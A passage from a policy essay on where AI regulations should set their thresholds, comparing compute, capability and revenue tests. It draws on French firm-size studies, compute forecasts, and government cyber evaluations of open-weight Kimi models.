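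Ordinary law protects less well against the gravest risks, since it mostly acts after the harm and a small company could not pay for a catastrophe. The exemption therefore depends on small developers being unable to build models with catastrophic abilities, which becomes less true each year. Lehane himself wrote that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach "today's frontier" and become widely available. If "frontier" always means the best handful of models, a model as dangerous as today's best would go unregulated in two years, once better ones existed. Defining it as a fixed level of danger would keep such models covered, but the law would then reach many more developers.

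Amodei's answer is to test open-weight models as they approach the frontier, which he says the Trump administration reportedly plans to do. That would narrow the gap, but it would mean giving up the simple promise that smaller developers have nothing to fear.

### When a challenger reaches the line

The exemption hurts competition by ending just as a company becomes a serious rival to incumbents. A company that trains small models may be no threat to OpenAI and is exempt, but it must comply with the law once it builds a model good enough to take OpenAI's customers. Incumbents can't reliably identify future rivals, but a threshold singles them out, because a company that crosses it has shown that it can compete.

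The burden is still uneven at that point. If the duties cost $25 million a year, they would take about 0.04 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but more than 8 percent of revenue for a challenger that has $300 million in sales and has raised enough money to train one frontier model. Investors can anticipate this, so they may value the challenger less even while it is exempt.

The usual reply is Wilson's, that such a company has far larger expenses. *Ninety-five theses on AI* argues that requiring safety tests and disclosures for training runs above $100 million creates no meaningful barrier to entry compared with the cost of the computing. The price of the tests is unlikely to deter investors willing to spend that much on a model. An approval process of uncertain length might deter them, so the reply is more convincing for tests and reports than for licensing.

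Lawmakers can also limit the burden through a revenue test. If the heavy duties start only when a company earns $500 million a year, a cost of $25 million cannot exceed 5 percent of its revenue, and the share shrinks as the company grows. A challenger would face only the lighter duties while it was still finding customers. An exemption for older models also helps at this stage, because a company waiting for approval of its first frontier model can keep selling its smaller ones, whereas it might have nothing to sell under a license that covered every model.

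### Firms that stay below the line

A threshold can also discourage firms from growing. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many employment duties begin when a firm has 50 workers. These include setting up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, creating a health and safety committee, and sharing profits with staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. It found many more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

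Garicano and colleagues explain this by comparing a firm's profit just below the threshold with its profit above it. Suppose a firm earns €490,000 with 49 workers and would earn €520,000 with 55, but would then have to pay €40,000 for the new duties. Growing would leave it with €480,000, so it stays at 49. If it had enough business to employ 65 people and earn €560,000, it would keep €520,000 after paying for the duties, so it would cross the threshold. Firms therefore cluster at 49 workers, leaving a gap just above. In one of the illustrations, with a 1 percent tax on labor and a small fixed cost, no firm in the model employs between 50 and 59 people.

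There were also fewer firms above the gap than the pattern among small firms would predict. Garicano and colleagues inferred from this that the duties raised the cost of labor as much as a 2.3 percent tax would. For a firm with 100 workers who cost €50,000 each, that comes to €115,000 a year. Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if French wages could fall freely. These figures compare France with a country that has no such duties, so they do not measure the cost of having a threshold. Applying the duties to firms of every size would also have been expensive.

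The study also supports the claim that exempt firms gain when their larger rivals are regulated. In the version with flexible wages, the profits of small firms rose by about 7 percent, while those of large firms fell by more than 1 percent. Large firms hired fewer people, which lowered wages, and small firms benefited from the cheaper labor without bearing the duties. Exempt AI companies would probably gain less, because frontier safety rules are unlikely to change the price of engineers or chips by much, but the direction of the effect matches what Amodei claims for his proposals.

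Other economists dispute that the French firms stopped growing. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) counted workers from payroll records, which employers can't easily falsify, instead of the figure each firm declares on its tax return, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms under-reporting their workforce jumped from about 50 percent to about 70 percent at the threshold, and these firms went on growing as fast as comparable ones. They were mostly hiding their size, at little risk, because inspectors ignored the tax-return figure. Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data and obtained similar cost estimates, which depend more on the shortage of larger firms than on the spike. The cost of the duties remains unsettled, but the findings of Askenazy and colleagues make it hard to treat the spike itself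 as evidence of lost growth.

A Cato Institute research brief reports work by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and Van Reenen on the same threshold. They found that the share of firms with patents dropped sharply just below 50 employees, and that firms there responded less than others when export demand rose. They estimated that the duties reduced total innovation by about 5.8 percent. Most of the reduction came from weaker incentives for firms already above a certain size, and it affected only patents for incremental improvements. A company with a radical idea expected to grow far beyond 50 workers if it succeeded, so the duties mattered less to its decision. Askenazy and colleagues list this work among studies that generally use declared headcounts, which makes the drop near the threshold less certain.

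AI developers would face a similar choice at a compute threshold. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could trim it by 6 percent, stay below 10^26 and end up with almost the same model. Regulators would then not supervise a model about as capable as some that they do supervise. A company that needed five times the threshold would have to give up 80 percent of its computation, and its customers would notice the difference. At the current rate of growth, a developer that stayed under a fixed threshold would be using less than a third as much computation as the leaders after one year and about a twelfth as much after two. Any company trying to catch the leaders is making the sort of radical bet that the French threshold did not seem to discourage, so a compute threshold would probably deter companies content to sell good, cheap models more than future rivals of OpenAI.

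The French experience also suggests that firms will misreport a number if nobody checks it. A developer calculates its own training compute, and an official who sees only the finished model can't easily confirm the figure.

### Incumbents and the choice of line

The companies that would be subject to frontier duties have been among the most active in proposing where those duties should begin. Their interests can distort the threshold in either direction, making it low enough to cover challengers or high enough to exempt the incumbents themselves. In 2023 the blog Jabberwocking pointed out that OpenAI wanted to regulate only superintelligence, which the blog expected to be most of two decades away, and to leave everything then on sale alone. That forecast now looks much too slow, but the criticism was fair. A rule that covered none of OpenAI's products would have placed no burden on the company,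 whatever its effect on startups.

Anthropic's objection to the threshold in SB 1047 is harder to interpret. A higher threshold would have helped challengers, as Amodei says. It might also have kept Anthropic itself outside the law for longer, since the company was a small fraction of its present size in 2024. Amodei does not mention this possibility in his post. By 2026 Anthropic was supporting duties that plainly cover it, which makes it more plausible now than in 2024 that the company objected in order to help challengers.

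The interests of incumbents and the public are hardest to separate on open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and noted that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Within days, OpenAI and Google signed a letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urging Washington not to restrict open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Nvidia also has an interest, because people who run open models need chips.

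A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would likely support duties that cover open models. But Amodei wants those duties to begin near the frontier, where closed models would face them too, and a dangerous ability is no safer in a model that anyone can download. The commercial effect depends on how close to the frontier the duties begin. A test that applied only to open models as capable as Anthropic's best would affect very few competitors, while one that began a year behind the frontier would cover many of the cheap models that businesses now use instead of paying for Claude.

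Sutskever's views show why a numerical threshold in a statute protects open projects better than a general promise does. In 2023, around the time he signed the post that exempted open projects below the threshold, he predicted that everyone would soon see the open release of powerful AI as unwise. Explaining why OpenAI had become more secretive, he said that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", as quoted in Fortune. His two positions are consistent, since an open model could be harmless at one level of capability and dangerous at another. But someone who expects open models to reach the dangerous level soon gives up little by exempting them until then.

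## Drawing the line by training compute

Policymakers in the United States and Europe have mostly based their thresholds on training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26.

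### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities or count its users. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists this among six reasons to consider compute the most suitable measure then available.

Compute is linked to capability through scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as developers use more compute to train larger models on more data. Models that predict better usually do better at tasks such as programming, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them. Heim and Koessler stress that each of these links is imprecise, which makes compute a crude guide to danger. But compute is hard to manipulate. A developer could adjust a model's score on a particular test without changing much else, whereas cutting compute to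 stay under a threshold, with the same methods, produces a weaker model.

Finally, compute is an attractive basis for an exemption because it tracks the cost of training. Assuming a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, Heim and Koessler estimated that a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, not counting staff or trial runs. A threshold of 10^26 therefore exempted university groups and most startups without regulators having to examine their finances.

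### Working out the number

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a formula:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40 percent of it:

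10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second

At that rate, the company reaches 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26, the American threshold, in about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, it would reach the American threshold in about 29 days.

A developer can also start from the model's design. For many standard language models, the Commission accepts this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

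A token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to predict the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

The Commission asks only that the estimate be accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 may have used 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the line. This tolerance matters little in practice because the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate they grow 30 percent in about ten weeks.

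Officials can't easily confirm a developer's compute figure from the finished model, but Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company could confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design. Without such records, outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI listed 33 models, none later than mid-2025, that it believed had reached 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it could not rule out. It rated its estimate as highly precise for only nine of the 33. For several others it estimated compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models whose compute was known. Verification would become harder if developers learned to spread one large run over many small clusters, a possibility that *The Closing Window* (2026) considers one of the main threats to training thresholds.

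### How a fixed line drifts

According to Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, none of the policies that set thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 operations justified those numbers. Specialists do not agree on a number either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. The level above which they would prohibit training ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

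Wherever a fixed compute threshold is set, more models cross it every year. To forecast how many, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training models for release. They then divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast from trends in investment, chip prices and the number of models released.

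| Forecast | Date | Models above 10^26, middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Start of 2027 | about 30 | about 10 to 80 |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Kumar and Manning expected 165 models above the European line by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306. The two forecasts agree, but they are not independent because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. The number of regulated models could also differ from the forecasts, since a model sold only in China would not fall under the EU's rules, while a heavily modified version of an existing model might add to the total.

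The situation in 2026 is hard to see from outside because the leading developers publish few figures. Epoch AI's middle forecast was about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of the year and 30 by the end. The Commission can demand information, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. The article did not name the companies, and some may not have a model above 10^25. Still, that is more than four times the seven companies that Sexton credited with a frontier model in May.

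A fixed line also becomes cheaper to reach. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, the training run that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.6 million in 2026. A line at 10^25 will therefore eventually cover companies that are not frontier developers, which is part of Sacks's criticism.

The opposite problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the amount needed falls threefold a year:

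- today: 10^26
- after one year: 3.3 × 10^25
- after two years: 1.1 × 10^25

Two years from now, a developer could match a model that American law covers today using a ninth of the compute, well below the American threshold. About five weeks later, it could match the same model while staying below the European threshold too.

Hooker's evidence for this trend is that some small models outperform large ones. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily beat Falcon, an earlier open model with 180 billion parameters. The gap in parameters overstates the reduction in compute, because Meta trained its small model on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the Commission's approximation, training took 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama had 4 percent of Falcon's parameters but used about 19 percent of its compute. That fivefold reduction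 is still large enough to bring a model under a threshold.

Heim and Koessler found good reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Better methods are a reason to lower it, while cheaper computing and evidence that the models just above it are harmless are reasons to raise it. The EU Act lets the Commission change the number. Heim and Koessler argue that it should rise with the frontier, since the Act describes high-impact models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

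A threshold that rises automatically would keep the number of regulated models from growing each year. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Hooker also recommends a threshold that adjusts to the models released each year. But a rising threshold would exempt more capable models. If it starts at 10^26 and rises fourfold a year, it reaches 1.6 × 10^27 after two years, when 1.1 × 10^25 is enough to match today's regulated models. A developer could then use about 140 times as much compute as it needed to match them and still be exempt. This may be acceptable if the danger comes from abilities no model has had before, since the threshold always covers the largest training runs, but it is a poor rule if the danger comes from a known ability, such as help with making a biological weapon.

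### What training compute misses

Drift takes years, but some techniques can put a model on the wrong side of a line immediately.

After the first stage of training, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made its R1 model this way in January 2025 from an earlier model called V3. By the company's own figures, R1 solved about twice as many problems as V3 in a hard school mathematics competition. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, or about 4 × 10^24 operations if each chip runs at 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent utilization. One of the world's strongest models at the time was therefore built from a model trained with less than half the compute of the European line.

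Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the first stage, partly because later training usually added around 1 percent to the total, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of for a language model. That reason has weakened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the early focus on the first stage as an example of how a proxy for danger can fail, because reinforcement learning has since become relatively more important. The EU counts all compute that contributes to a model's abilities before release, and California's SB 53 also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the first stage and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, California counts 1.2 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

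Neither method counts the computing a model uses when it answers a question. A model can perform better by working through a problem at length, or by trying it hundreds of times and keeping the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26. An answer that normally costs a cent would then cost $1 to $10. That is too much for a free chatbot, but somebody who needs fifty answers about a pathogen would pay only $50 to $500.

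In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that the gains from more computing at the time of use level off unless engineers do substantial further research, and that a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make use of 100,000 times more computing. He also explains that lawmakers can't simply add use-time computing to the total, because the total would then depend partly on how each customer uses the model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold regime imposes duties based on use-time computing.

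Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10^26 operations and uses its answers to train a small one with 3 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidelines, the large model's training does not count toward the small one's total, but the compute used to produce the answers does, unless those answers are publicly available. If the large model wrote 100 solutions and the developer kept the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Pistillo and Villalobos would go further and assume that reusing a model saves up to a factor of ten in compute, so the small model would count as 3 × 10^25.

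The Commission's choice is lenient but easy to defend. If the whole 10^26 counted, a model small enough to run on a phone would be subject to the same duties as a frontier model. The leniency benefits large companies as well as small ones. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's "mini" models of 2024 and 2025 were probably under 10^25, although the full-size versions were probably above it.

### Models built on someone else's weights

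The last gap concerns fine-tuning, which here means further training another developer's open-weight model. A startup may take an open model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and use another 10^23 to adapt it to legal work. If lawmakers counted the total compute, the startup would become a frontier developer. If they counted only the compute the startup used itself, almost nobody who modified an open model would reach the threshold.

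The Commission decided that a company that modifies a model becomes its legal provider if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the limit for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. A company that stays below the limit has no duties as a provider of the model. One that exceeds it has to document only its own changes if the original is an ordinary model, but takes on all the duties of a systemic-risk provider if the original has systemic risk.

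California's vetoed SB 1047 set absolute thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuning a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a stricter proportion for American rules, 15 percent of the original compute, because fine-tuning measurably improved a model's general performance, by about 2 percent, once it used 14.4 percent of that compute.

Ordinary modifications fall far below all of these limits. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the original model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and the Commission says that few modifications may currently reach a third. The exemption is about as generous as it can be for a small company that adapts open models. But it does little for safety, because removing a model's safeguards or teaching it a dangerous specialty takes only a small training run.

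The proportion can also produce odd results. A company that uses 4 × 10^23 operations to modify a model that took 10^24 to train becomes a provider, but one that uses 10^25 to modify the big Llama model does not. The Commission says that training on the same extra data takes more compute in a larger model, so an absolute limit would have treated modifiers of large models more harshly.

### Compute as a first filter

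Hooker concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Small models kept improving, researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, and some harms, such as toxic output and leaks of private data, already occurred far below either line. Hooker also feared that developers would exploit vague counting rules, and proposed an index combining several measures of performance instead of compute alone. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian developer smaller than the American leaders. The company has an interest in where the rules begin, though that does not make the argument wrong.

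Heim and Koessler replied that this critique misunderstood the purpose of the thresholds. Like the Institute for Law & AI, they want compute to serve only as a first filter, with the developer's obligations then based on tests of the model's abilities. They compare this approach to American environmental rules, under which officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and study the site in detail only if it does.

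European law mostly follows this approach. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations carries systemic risk, though the developer can try to show that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Its guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but a system that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose even at 10^24. As Sexton notes, California and New York have no equivalent explicit power to designate a model below their thresholds based on its abilities.

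That power matters because only one kind of filtering mistake can be corrected later. Further tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but a dangerous model that it misses is not tested. Heim and Koessler thought that large misses were unlikely for the time being. They put the gain from techniques applied after the main training run at 5 to 20 times the training compute, and did not expect such techniques to let a model skip several generations. The hundredfold trade-off that Pistillo and Villalobos described a year later is well above that range, so Hooker's warning has proved more accurate on this point.

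### Catching small firms and missing dangerous models

Incumbents gain most when the compute threshold is too low. Suppose the duties cost $2 million a year. They would add more than half to the cost of a $3.6 million final training run, about the 2026 price of 10^25 operations, but only 0.4 percent to the cost of a $500 million run. With a threshold of 10^26, the cheapest covered run would cost about $36 million, and the duties would add less than 6 percent.

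So far, even the lower line seems to have covered few small firms. The 33 models that Epoch AI listed came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of them. The others included Meta, Nvidia, Huawei, ByteDance and Aramco. Only a few, such as Mistral and Inflection, were startups, and they had raised a great deal of money. Forecasts suggest that this will change by 2028. With fourfold annual growth from Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 3 in early 2025, the largest training run of early 2028 would use about 3 × 10^28, some 3,000 times the European line, so a company far behind the leaders could still face the same paperwork.

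A compute threshold harms safety when it exempts dangerous models, and no threshold avoids this entirely. R1 would have escaped a threshold of 10^25, which only a few dozen models had passed at the time. A threshold of 10^24 would have caught R1, but also many weaker models and their developers. Incumbents gain nothing when a threshold misses a model like R1, and they may lose, since they pay for tests that an equally capable rival avoids. If lawmakers set the threshold low, they can spare small companies with a separate test of company size, but if they set it high, they need some way to find dangerous models that took little compute to train.

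## Drawing the line by capability or company size

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Lawmakers could instead use the model's capabilities, which are more closely tied to the danger it poses, or the developer's size, which better indicates whether it can afford to comply. Each measure has its own flaws, which is why the state laws already combine two of them.

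### From a danger to a pass mark

To set a capability threshold, lawmakers first name a dangerous ability, such as helping an untrained person make a known biological weapon. Specialists then build tests for it, someone decides what result is too high, and the law attaches duties to any model that reaches that result.

The leading developers already set voluntary capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels for biological and chemical threats. A model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Anthropic's 2025 framework had a similar level for models that help people with,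 for example, an undergraduate science degree.

These definitions are only a first step, because no single score shows whether a model gives "meaningful help." When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the level that required them, though it had not established that it had. A large company can take this precaution fairly easily, but for a startup with the same ambiguous results, it could mean months of extra work.

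Governments have also been vague about the standard a model must meet. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on "unspecified criteria". ARI does not want to leave the matter to the companies either. It writes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all backed away from or found ways around their safety promises in the past two years.

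Choosing the pass mark is difficult even with good tests. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scored how far each model got toward a working attack (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. K3 never reached the most serious stage, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine. The best models reached it on 20 flaws.

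The institutes also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A regulator would exempt K3 if the threshold were running any program on the target, but not if it were completing the network attack even once.

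A model can also fall outside the rule by luck. If K3's true success rate on the network were 10 percent, it would fail all ten attempts in about 35 percent of tests and be exempt, yet an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time. If the test had 30 attempts, K3's chance of failing them all would drop to about 4 percent. The simulated network had no defenders, however, so even a model that completes the attack every time might not get into a well-protected company.

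### Testing a model to learn that it is exempt

A capability threshold exempts weak models, but a developer can be sure that its model is weak only by testing it. Wilson (2024) estimates that a good set of tests costs about $235,000. If 500 small developers each had to prove that a model was harmless, they would spend $117.5 million in total, mostly on models that were obviously harmless. The exemption would spare them the later duties but not the fixed cost of testing, so incumbents would keep much of the advantage that the exemption was meant to remove.

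Lawmakers could instead exempt untested models, but developers would then have a reason not to test them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call this incentive perverse, because the public relies on developers to find out what the newest models can do. They add that dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. A capability threshold is therefore much easier to apply to a model's release than to its training.

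The usual remedy is the compute filter that Heim and Koessler favored. Compute determines which developers must test their models, and the results determine which have further duties. If ten models are above the compute threshold, the tests cost $2.35 million instead of $117.5 million. Developers above the threshold also can't avoid further duties by not testing, though they could test half-heartedly. Models score higher when engineers adapt the tools and instructions to them, and a developer hoping for a low score could skip that work. This is a reason to have an independent evaluator run or check the tests.

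Compute can also be a trigger for retesting. In its first safety framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest a model whenever its effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Moonshot AI's K3 shows why a single test isn't enough. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's October model as K3 with much more training. In three months, the share of tasks solved on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws rose from 33.3 percent to 81 percent.

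A compute filter still misses capable models that took little compute to train, but a public body can test those itself. The two institutes published their results on K3 a week after its launch. Running such tests is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Building the network and paying the specialists are the expensive parts, and a government could pay for those once on behalf of every developer. That would help small firms more than an exemption they had to prove they qualified for. Public testing would work less well for biology, where the tests often have to establish whether a person could carry out the laboratory work with the model's help.

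### Absolute and relative lines

An absolute line covers every model with a given ability, no matter how many there are or who makes them, while a relative line covers only models near the current best. OpenAI wants to regulate a "handful" of laboratories, and Anthropic wants to leave trailing companies free to catch up. Both aims suggest a relative line.

Suppose one law covers any model that scores at least 30 percent on the Chrome test, and another covers any model that scores at least half the leaders' average. In July 2026 half the leaders' average was 38 percent, so K3, at 32 percent, would have been covered by the absolute line but exempt from the relative one. A model that scores 45 percent would have been covered by the relative line in July, but would become exempt once the leaders' average passed 90 percent, even though it could do as much damage as before.

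A relative line helps challengers. It keeps the number of regulated companies small, and a company has no frontier duties until it has nearly caught up with the leaders. The added risk depends on how quickly dangerous abilities spread from the leaders to everyone else. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, on hacking tasks, leading open-weight models in 2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. On a broad index of abilities, Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

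Because open models trail the best closed models by only months, small drafting choices decide whether the law covers them. A rule covering models within three months of the best would typically exempt the leading open-weight model, while a six-month rule would typically cover it. Whether a six-month rule covered that model could also depend on whether regulators used public or private tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of about four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see.

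Supporters of a relative line can argue that regulating a model prevents little harm if people can already download another with the same dangerous ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed for this reasoning by letting the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

But the argument works only if the earlier model is just as easy to misuse. The developer of a closed model can ban dangerous customers, but nobody can do that once an open model has the same abilities. CAISI, the American institute, notes that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. An ability may therefore do more harm when it reaches open models than when it first appears, and by then a relative line may no longer cover it. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and that gap is shrinking.

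### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro through its own services on October 23, 2026, and published the weights in early November, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. On a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7 percent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. Its general abilities are therefore near the frontier.

Moonshot tried to make an exception for hacking. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the company removed cyber-related data from the training material and said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Despite the word "absolute", this limit is relative, because the cyber capability it permits rises with that of the best existing model.

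The scores that Moonshot published on its exploit test, which Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported, show how much depends on the kind of line:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| K3, released in July | 33.3% |

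By a relative standard, the cuts worked. They moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it, so the release did not raise the level of hacking skill available for free. By an absolute standard, they removed only about a tenth of the model's score, and the model Moonshot gave away in November solved more than twice as many tasks as the one it gave away in July. A law covering any model that solved half the tasks would have exempted K3 and covered the other three.

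Models less capable than the best ones can already do real damage. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, turned public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working attacks on six releases of the browser.

An absolute line has a serious drawback for competition, though. A duty to maintain effective safeguards would in practice stop Moonshot from publishing its weights, since it can't monitor private copies, and its customers would move to companies selling closed models. Keeping the list of dangerous abilities short would limit that effect. K3.1 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on coding even after Moonshot cut some of its hacking skill, which suggests that a developer can make such cuts and still compete. Deeper cuts might have hurt its coding, since both skills depend on understanding how programs work and fail, but nobody outside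 Moonshot knows.

National law would also reach only some developers. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues in the firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that blocking American companies from offering a model achieves little if people can download a similar one from abroad. This is a strong objection to an absolute line enforced by one country, but a weaker one to a duty to test, which warns defenders about a new ability wherever the model comes from.

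### Revenue

Andreessen Horowitz prefers a threshold based on company size. It invests in AI startups, so it gains if regulation starts late in a company's growth, but its argument against a training-cost threshold rests on an accounting problem that exists regardless of the firm's interests.

*To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argues that thresholds based on a model's cost are hard to apply because several companies often contribute to one model. If one developer spends $10 million adapting a model that cost another $40 million, the law has to say whether the result cost $10 million or $50 million. In a more extreme case, Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the last step in making one of DeepSeek's small models cost under $1,000, while all the research behind it, by DeepSeek and by Meta, whose model DeepSeek used, cost close to $1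 billion. A startup that downloads a foreign developer's weights also can't look up what that developer spent on them.

Training-cost thresholds also exempt fewer startups than they seem to. Appenzeller says that some startups a16z works with had spent $100 million on training within their first year. He describes the typical company as perhaps seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. Writing an impact report would slow such a team badly, even though it has plenty of money.

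Revenue is easier to measure than capability, and a company usually has a lawyer by the time its sales are large. Inflation lowers a revenue threshold in real terms, but far more slowly than falling computing costs lower the price of reaching a compute threshold. Moonshot uses a revenue threshold in its license for K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company must sign a separate agreement if it offers the model to others as a service and makes more than $20 million a year.

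a16z's interest matters most in the choice of threshold. Appenzeller and Perault reasonably consider a proposed Colorado threshold of $5 million too low. They mention a $550 billion cutoff from a federal competition bill and a Texas proposal of $100 billion as examples to follow. The Texas threshold would exempt even Anthropic, which has revenue of $65 billion a year.

Even the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 concerns a16z. It knows of one company that reached $500 million in annual sales after about 15 months with only tens of employees, and says the threshold would put that company in the same compliance category as Google. But the sales figure was a run rate, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year. If monthly sales had risen steadily from zero, the company would have earned only about $310 million in those 15 months, and SB 53 counts revenue from the previous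 calendar year. The law's heavy duties also apply only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, so a company that sells an application built on someone else's model has no duties under it.

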